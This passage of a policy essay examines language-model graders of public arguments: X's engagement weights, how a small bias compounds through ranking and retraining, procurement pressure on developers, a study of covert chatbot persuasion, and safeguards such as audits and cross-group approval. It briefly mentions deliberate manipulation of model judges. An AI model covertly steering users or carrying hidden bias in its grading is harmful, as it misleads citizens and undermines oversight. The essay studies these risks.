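Jigsaw is closing Perspective API. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day and offers no direct help with moving to a replacement. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) draw lessons for researchers who have relied on the service as a measuring instrument. Unless Jigsaw releases the models, nobody will be able to use them to repeat the two Perspective tests, and websites that filter comments with the service will have to choose another grader, which will score comments differently.

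### What X does with Grok

X could apply a model grader to more public argument than any of these experiments did. In October 2025, Musk announced that Grok would "literally read every post". The stated purpose was to match users with the content they were most likely to find interesting, which may be badly argued.

The code that X has published fits that purpose. According to xAI's *x algorithm*, a model adapted from Grok predicts how likely a user is to engage with each post, and the ranking combines these predictions:

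> score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Here p is the predicted probability of an action, such as a reply, and w is its weight. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, which examines the August 2026 version, counts about sixty such predictions. A like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20, and reporting the post −234. Each expected second of viewing added 0.004.

The table applies these five weights to two invented posts about the high street, one that argues carefully for closure and one that insults drivers.

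| Prediction | Careful post | Points | Insulting post | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 6% | 0.03 | 4% | 0.02 |
| Reply | 1% | 0.05 | 8% | 0.40 |
| Copy the link | 0.5% | 0.10 | 0.5% | 0.10 |
| Viewing time | 40 seconds | 0.16 | 15 seconds | 0.06 |
| Report | 0.01% | −0.02 | 0.05% | −0.12 |
| **Total** | | **0.32** | | **0.46** |

The insulting post ranks higher because more people are likely to reply to it, and an angry reply counts as much as a thoughtful one. It would rank lower only if the model predicted that more than about 11 in 10,000 readers would report it. Good reasons can improve a post's ranking only by changing what readers do.

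X's models do make some judgements about posts themselves. *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed*, by Aras, found that one component gives posts a quality score and a "slop" score, and scores replies from 0 to 3 after looking at the surrounding conversation. Including the conversation is sensible because it gives the model the earlier remarks that Liu's models lacked. But X has not published the instructions the model receives, and Aras could not establish how the feed uses the scores. The quality score comes from a file whose name includes "banger", slang for a hit, so it may measure a post's likely popularity.

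Outsiders can learn less from the newly published code of X's algorithm than from earlier versions. Gregor Wiedemann points out in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that earlier versions openly contained special measurements for Musk's posts and for Republican and Democratic posts. In the newer version, a trained model controls the selection, and a preference inside it would not appear as a line of code.

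Some recent changes at X might help careful writers a little. In October 2026, IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* reported that X was developing models to predict how long people view a post and whether they finish reading it. This could favour a full explanation over a slogan, although long comments put off Jigsaw's readers, and people also read gripping rumours to the end. In December, *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, by Mick, a user who follows releases of X's code, described labels that Grok puts on posts that push people to reply. The code includes a rule that gives such posts no credit for predicted replies, but Mick could not confirm that the rule was active. If it is, it would penalize one kind of bait but would not reward better reasons.

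### Scores that readers can see

A website could also show the grades next to an argument without changing the order. Readers of the high-street argument might see "relevance 3, sufficiency 1" and notice that one town is weak evidence. They might also mistake the 1 for a verdict on closing the street, or ignore it because they distrust the model.

None of the experiments described above showed readers a score for argument quality, so they give no direct evidence about which of these reactions would be most common. The re-ranking tests are a poor guide because their participants saw different comments but not the grades behind them. Forethought's proposals for highlighting rhetoric would also need a trial with readers before anyone could say that they work.

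The form of a label may also matter. *Improving Group Deliberation* cites Danry and colleagues (2023), who found that people judged logic more accurately when a model framed its explanation as a question than when it simply explained. A label such as "Did the closure cause the gain?" would leave the judgement to readers and, if the finding holds for public arguments, may help them more than a score of 1 for sufficiency.

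A useful trial would compare at least three groups of readers: one that sees no marks, one that sees the model's marks and one that sees random marks. If random marks changed opinions as much as the model's did, readers would be following the marks and not learning from them. After reading, all participants would answer factual questions about the issue and look for the flaw in a new, unmarked argument. Some topics should have known answers, so that researchers can tell whether beliefs became more accurate or only changed.

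Such a trial would have to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about

> n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

readers. For an effect of 0.1, that is about 1,570 in each group. For one as small as the 0.027 that Stray and colleagues found, it is about 21,500, though measuring people before and after would reduce the number. A platform with millions of users could run a trial of that size in a few days, whereas the council could probably detect only a large effect.

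## How graders' views could become entrenched, and what would limit it

Entrenchment is a slow process in which a grader's scores affect what people write, read or train models on, so that the grader's views become harder to dislodge. It could start from a bias too small for anyone to notice. A platform could test within days whether scores change what readers believe, but it would take far longer to learn whether a grader changes how people write and what developers train later graders on.

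### From a small bias to a larger one

Suppose 1,000 people write to the council about closing the high street, half for and half against, and the two sets of submissions are equally good. A slight bias in the grader raises the marks of submissions for closure by 0.2 standard deviations on average, which is a tenth of a point if the standard deviation is half a point. A randomly chosen submission for closure will then have a higher mark than a randomly chosen one against it about 56% of the time.

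The councillors have no time for 1,000 submissions, so they ask for the top 100. If each side's marks follow a bell curve with the same spread, the shares of each side above a cutoff c are

> for closure: 1 − Φ(c − 0.1)
>
> against closure: 1 − Φ(c + 0.1)

Here c is measured in standard deviations from the overall average, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The two shares must average 10%, which puts c at about 1.29. Then 11.7% of the submissions for closure and 8.3% of those against it get through, so the councillors read about 59 for closure and 41 against.

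The table gives the favoured side's share of places for other biases and cutoffs.

| Bias in standard deviations | Top half shown | Top tenth shown | Top hundredth shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 54% | 57% |
| 0.2 | 54% | 59% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 71% | 80% |

A strict cutoff enlarges the bias because two bell curves that nearly overlap in the middle differ by a much larger proportion at the far end. The council could undo most of this by choosing its 100 submissions at random from the top half, which would give closure 54 places instead of 59. But councillors would then read some weaker arguments and miss some of the best.

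The later steps are harder to calculate. Residents see which submissions were read and imitate them, or ask a chatbot to. Text in the style the grader scores highly, with premises it rates as plausible, becomes more common. Developers then train new models on that text, and people who have become used to it rate the arguments in the next corpus. A new grader picks up the old bias and looks accurate because the raters share that bias.

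A simple equation describes how far this could go:

> next grader's bias = b + r × present grader's bias

Here b is the bias a new grader would have without the present grader's influence, and r is the fraction of the present grader's bias that passes to the next grader through its effect on writers and raters. If b is 0.1 standard deviations and r is 0.5, successive graders have biases of 0.1, 0.15, 0.175 and so on, approaching b/(1 − r), or 0.2. At that limit, the favoured side's share of the top tenth is 59%, up from 54% with the first grader. If r is 0.9, the limit is 1 standard deviation, and if r is 1 or more, the bias grows without limit. The size of the danger therefore depends mostly on r, which nobody seems to have measured for graders of arguments.

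### Evidence for the later steps

The first step, a bias in the marks, is well supported for style but much less so for political side. The evidence for the later steps comes mostly from related fields.

Schools and testing companies have known for decades that people can tailor their writing to a scoring program. For *Stumping E-Rater* (2001), Powers, Burstein and colleagues invited writers to try to fool the program that helped score essays for business-school admissions. One writer repeated the same few paragraphs over and over and got a top mark. In 2014 Les Perelman, a former writing director at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and a group of students built a generator that turned a few keywords into fluent nonsense, which also got high marks from scoring programs.

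These demonstrations show that what the programs rewarded differed from good writing. They don't show that ordinary candidates exploited the difference, and a human examiner also marked the business-school essays, which made nonsense a poor strategy. Pupils adapt to human examiners too, for example by learning to write five-paragraph essays. Language models are much harder to fool with repetition than the programs of 2001, so they would probably influence writers more subtly, for example by encouraging more summaries and more polite acknowledgements of opposing views.

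There is better evidence that writing with a language model makes texts more alike. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2024), Padmakumar and He had people write argumentative essays alone, with GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. Essays written with InstructGPT resembled each other more than those written alone, while GPT-3 had no clear effect. The similarity came mainly from the model's sentences, and the writers' own sentences were no less varied. So people used the model's text without learning to write like it, at least over a single essay. Grades would add an incentive that this experiment lacked, and a market trader who keeps losing marks for informal English may use more of the model's text each time.

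Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked about 1,500 people to write on whether social media is good for society. Those given a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side wrote more in favour of that side, and their answers to a later survey leaned the same way. If the effect lasts, people who write with a slanted assistant would bring some of its slant to their work as raters. The study measured opinions shortly afterwards, so it is weak evidence about whether the effect lasts for years.

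Text written by models can also reach later models. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, an audit of the encyclopedia that xAI's Grok writes, cites a January 2026 report that ChatGPT was using Grokipedia as a source, and warns that developers may train future models on it. A few hundred submissions to a town's consultation, however, would be a negligible part of any training set, so r would be close to zero. It would be larger if a platform with hundreds of millions of users ranked posts by argument quality, and largest if a developer used the marks as the reward in training, because the grader's preferences could then affect the new model without first influencing human writers.

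The danger also grows when many institutions use the same grader. Suppose a resident sends an average argument to the council, a newspaper and three websites, each of which publishes the top tenth. With five independent graders, the chance that all of them turn it down is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If all five use the same model and rubric, it is 90%. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that employers who switch to a shared algorithm for ranking job applicants can make worse choices overall, even when the algorithm is more accurate than each employer's own judgement, because a mistake in the shared ranking misleads everyone at once. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) found in *Picking on the Same Person* that systems trained on the same data tended to fail the same people. Different models also share some errors, so using five suppliers would lower the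 resident's 90% chance of being rejected everywhere, though probably not to 59%.

None of these steps requires bad intentions, but people can also manipulate model graders deliberately. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on such attacks and on defences against them.

### Government pressure

A government can influence graders by choosing which models it buys. President Trump signed an executive order on such purchases on July 23, 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that answer factual questions truthfully and do not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). One reason it gives is a real failure in which an image model changed the race or sex of the Founding Fathers when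 users asked for pictures of them.

The order bans ideological dogmas in general but names only one, DEI, and lists unconscious bias and systemic racism among the concepts DEI incorporates. Suppose an agency uses a model to grade public comments on a policing rule, and one comment rests on the premise that systemic racism affects whom the police stop. A developer that wants to keep the contract has a reason to make the model slow to accept that premise, but no equally explicit reason to make it slow to accept an opposing one. The model's marks for acceptability could then shift without any official mentioning them. Nobody seems to have tested whether this has happened. Comparing how model versions from before and after the order grade the same matched arguments could provide some evidence, though the versions differ in many other ways.

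Other parts of the order would make capture harder. It bans developers from intentionally building in partisan judgements unless the user asked for them or can readily see them. A vendor can comply by disclosing the model's system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before any user's text. The order would therefore probably allow a slanted rubric that everyone can read, but not a hidden one.

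The Office of Management and Budget's subsequent guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), was milder. It repeats the ban on dogmas but drops the words "such as DEI". Axios, in *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025), observed that it reads more like the government's usual treatment of high-risk contracts. The guidance covers any language model an agency buys, whatever the use, except in national security systems, where it only encourages compliance. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the guidance lapses in December 2027 unless the office extends it. An agency that wants more assurance can ask for system prompts, results of bias tests that use pairs of political prompts, and disclosure of any changes the developer made to satisfy a foreign government. Hickok (2026)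 criticizes the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

Agencies have since applied these principles in different ways. In May, the Department of Energy issued its own *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) to implement the guidance. Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026) reports that a Pentagon memo of October 20 describes compliance as mandatory and supplies contract templates that staff can adapt.

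The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, instead softened its wording. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the final version of its AI contract clause mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles", along with the ban on embedding partisan judgements, and asks for "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. But the agency kept the right to run automated tests for "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors the government chooses, and it can suspend a model at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the vendor fixed the problem. The clause takes effect on October 19, 2026, with formal rulemaking to follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

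An open-ended power to suspend can influence a developer more than a precise rule, because the developer has to guess what officials will object to. The automated tests may rely on a model grader, and whoever writes that grader's rubric would then have some influence over every model the government buys. Developers usually sell much the same models to everyone, so a change made for federal buyers could also reach a town council that the order doesn't cover.

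China's rules are broader than the US order, which does not cover models for private customers. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which several ministries issued in July 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They require providers to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", whereas the US order states its aim as neutrality. The measures exempt organizations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the mainland public, but the exemption may make little difference to a foreign user if the developer trains one model for both markets. The tension in DeepSeek Reasoner's written reasoning between judging an argument and keeping to the government's position is what one would expect from the values requirement, though it could also come from the model's training text.

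### Reasons to expect less harm

A biased grader should be compared with whoever would otherwise choose what people read. Newspaper editors have political views, and a letters editor with a bias of 0.2 standard deviations would also give the favoured side 59% of the places. Engagement rankings have no stated standard of argument. A grader's rubric is at least written down, and a council can test the grader by running the same argument through it twice with one word changed, and can repeat the test more often than an editor would tolerate.

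The comparison is less favourable to the model when many institutions share it. If ten editors have independent biases with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard deviation of their average bias is 0.2/√10, or about 0.06. If ten newspapers use the same grader, averaging doesn't reduce its bias. Editors who trained at the same universities aren't independent either, so the real difference is smaller.

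The best evidence that hidden steering may be weak comes from Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and registered voters in three American states spent four weeks getting used to it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds about the policy.

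Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, compared with 0.36 for one open conversation. These effects correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points of support for a payment of $1,500 a month, and the 1-point effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

The chatbot had few opportunities to raise basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of the conversations, and 40% of the people in that group never encountered the topic, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But this only partly explains the small average effect of 0.034 standard deviations. Assignment to the persuasive chatbot raised the share of people who heard its case at least once by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those people was about 0.034/0.51, or 0.07 standard deviations, still a fifth of the effect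 of the open conversation. The chatbot's remarks were also short, with a median of 54 words about the policy in a conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

People who used the persuasive chatbot were also more likely to call it biased (by 0.12 standard deviations) and less willing to keep using it (by 0.11). Velez and colleagues argue that a company would have to steer people more often or more forcefully to have a large effect, which would make the company easier to catch.

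This is reassuring about chatbots, but it applies only partly to graders. A chatbot can raise a view only when the conversation allows it, while a grader marks every submission. Users can also notice a chatbot that keeps returning to basic income, but a councillor who reads 59 submissions for closure and 41 against can't tell that the split should have been even. However, a grader can't argue with anyone, and in other experiments, changing which posts people see has had small effects on their attitudes.

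So a slightly biased grader probably wouldn't change many residents' minds about the high street. It could still change the decision, because the councillors would hear more from one side, and the residents whose submissions they never read would lose their say. The experiment also tested only a change in the chatbot's instructions over eight weeks, not deeper training, and it provides little evidence about effects on writers over several generations of models.

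### What each safeguard would stop

A safeguard that works against a biased model may do nothing about a biased rubric, so a council should choose safeguards based on which route to capture worries it most.

| Safeguard | What it mainly blocks | Main cost or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Matched-argument audits | The model's own leanings | New test arguments for each topic, and a rerun for each version |
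| Hidden authorship | Leanings for or against certain authors | Hides relevant expertise; style remains visible |
| Published rubric, fixed model version | Hidden choices by the rubric-setter; quiet changes under pressure | Easier gaming; old faults stay |
| Ideologically mixed panel | One model's leanings | Shared errors remain |
| Separate scores for each rater group | The majority's view passing as everyone's | Many raters, who must reveal their views |
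| Approval across opposed groups | Gaming or pressure by one side | Either side can block; both can be wrong |
| Publicly chosen rubric | Control by a few rubric-setters | Slow; a majority can favour itself |
| Users' choice of grader | Control by any single owner | People may choose graders that flatter them |
| Appeals | Individual mistakes, whatever their cause | Staff time; confident people appeal most |

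Audits come first because a council has to measure the bias to know whether the other safeguards are needed or have worked. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders can look for it. A grader's bias likewise has to appear in its marks. The audit needs to be able to detect a bias of about a tenth of a point, since a bias of that size produced the 59 places, and a couple of hundred mirrored pairs would usually be enough. It also has to cover the subject being graded, because a model's leanings differ by topic.

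Someone other than the vendor should run the audit and keep the test arguments private, or the developer could train the model to pass. A council could share the cost with other towns, since test arguments about high streets would be useful to them too.

Hiding names from the model has little downside, as long as the people who check the factual premises can still see who supplied them. It does not protect the market trader, whose informal English remains in the text.

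Publishing the rubric lets residents object to its criteria, but it also lets campaign groups tailor their submissions to them. Publication is still the better choice for a public body, because well-connected groups would probably learn what the grader rewards anyway, while a trader without those connections would not. Publication does the most harm when the rubric is crude, such as one that counts words like "however". If the rubric instead rewards answering an objection, such as one about deliveries, a group that tailors its submission to the rubric has to answer that objection.

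Fixing the model version makes outside pressure easier to see. A developer may retrain its model after a minister complains, but a council that keeps the old version is unaffected until it switches, and it can first re-mark its audit arguments with the new version. A provider can withdraw a model unless the council can download its weights, but a contract for a hosted model can require notice. According to Will, the General Services Administration's clause gives vendors seven days to report a change that materially increases bias in a model's output, although it relies on the vendor to notice the increase.

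In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, a politically mixed panel of Claude, Grok, Mistral and DeepSeek rated 1,394 pairs of articles about politicians on a five-point scale from strongly biased against the person to strongly biased in favour. All four found more bias in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia, including Grok, which had written Grokipedia. That counts against the fear that a model will always approve of its own text, though Grok also found the smallest difference between the two encyclopedias.

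The models agreed much less about how strict to be. Claude rated 25% of the articles neutral and DeepSeek 87%, and alpha for the panel was 0.40. Claude found so much more bias everywhere that it would account for just over half of the gap between the encyclopedias in a simple mean of the four graders' marks. A council should therefore put each model's marks on a common scale before averaging them. Rescaling would not reveal an error that all four models share, and the audit had no human ratings to check the marks against.

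Separate scores for each group of raters keep disagreement visible. Residents might see that supporters of closure gave an argument 2.6 for sufficiency and opponents gave it 1.4, instead of seeing a single mark of 2.0. Romberg and colleagues argue that a minority view may later become the majority view, and that a model that has learned several groups' views is likely to cope better with that change than one trained on a single average. They also cite Romberg's (2022) work on predicting how subjective an argument's rating is, which a council could use to decide which marks need a human reader.

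Comparing two groups reliably takes many raters. If marks within a group have a standard deviation of 0.6, the difference between two groups of five raters has a standard error of 0.38, so only a wide split would be detectable. With 20 raters in each group, the standard error falls to 0.19, but 1,000 submissions would then need 40,000 ratings. The council could collect ratings for a sample of submissions and have a model predict the rest, though such predictions tend to be least accurate for people with unusual views.

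Community Notes, the system through which users of X add context to misleading posts, goes a step further and requires approval from people who usually disagree. Its published method predicts each rating of a note as

> rating = μ + i_rater + i_note + f_rater × f_note

Here μ is the average rating, and i_rater is how generous the rater usually is, which corrects for severity. The two f terms place raters and notes on a line of viewpoints. The program infers these positions from who agrees with whom, so raters don't have to state their politics. The last term, i_note, is the approval that shared viewpoints can't explain, and X shows a note only if i_note is high enough.

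Applying the method to arguments would change which ones rank highest. Suppose 90% of supporters of closure and 10% of opponents consider argument A good, while 60% of each side consider argument B good. If 80% of the raters are supporters, A's simple average is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%, and B's is 60%. The viewpoint terms account for most of A's lead, because it comes from one side, so B ranks higher. A campaign group gains little by recruiting a hundred friends to praise its argument, because the friends all rate alike.

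But those friends could also refuse to approve anything from the other side, and most proposed notes on X never get enough agreement to appear. The method also works better for claims that both sides can check than for new moral arguments, such as those for women's suffrage in 1850. A council could use cross-group approval to choose a few arguments that everyone should read, but would be unwise to use it to discard others.

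Under these methods, whoever wrote the rubric still controls it. Residents could choose the weights instead, for example through a randomly selected panel that hears the case for testimony and the case for published figures before it votes. There is some precedent, since in 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. A panel takes months and costs money, and its majority may still undervalue the kind of evidence the wheelchair user has. But it is harder to capture, because a retailers' association would have to persuade the panel in public, when it might otherwise have needed to persuade only one official in private. The panel should meet before anyone knows how the submissions score under each set of weights.

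On a website, each reader could pick a grader, so that no one owner's rubric governs what everyone sees. This is the strongest protection against a government or company that controls one grader, provided the alternatives don't all run on the same model. But opponents of closure may choose a grader that gives low scores to arguments for closure. Most people also keep the default, so whoever sets it retains much of the power. Choice doesn't help the council, which has to make one decision and needs its members to have read the same submissions.

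Appeals catch mistakes that general safeguards miss, such as a misread joke. If the council shows 100 submissions and a tenth of the other 900 authors appeal, someone has to read 90 submissions, about 15 hours' work at ten minutes each. The reader should not see the model's mark first, or they may only repeat it. Consultants will appeal more readily than market traders, who may assume that a low mark was deserved, so the council should also have people read a random sample of unappealed submissions. If the readers overturn far more low marks on one side than on the other, the council has found a possible bias and can test for it with matched arguments.
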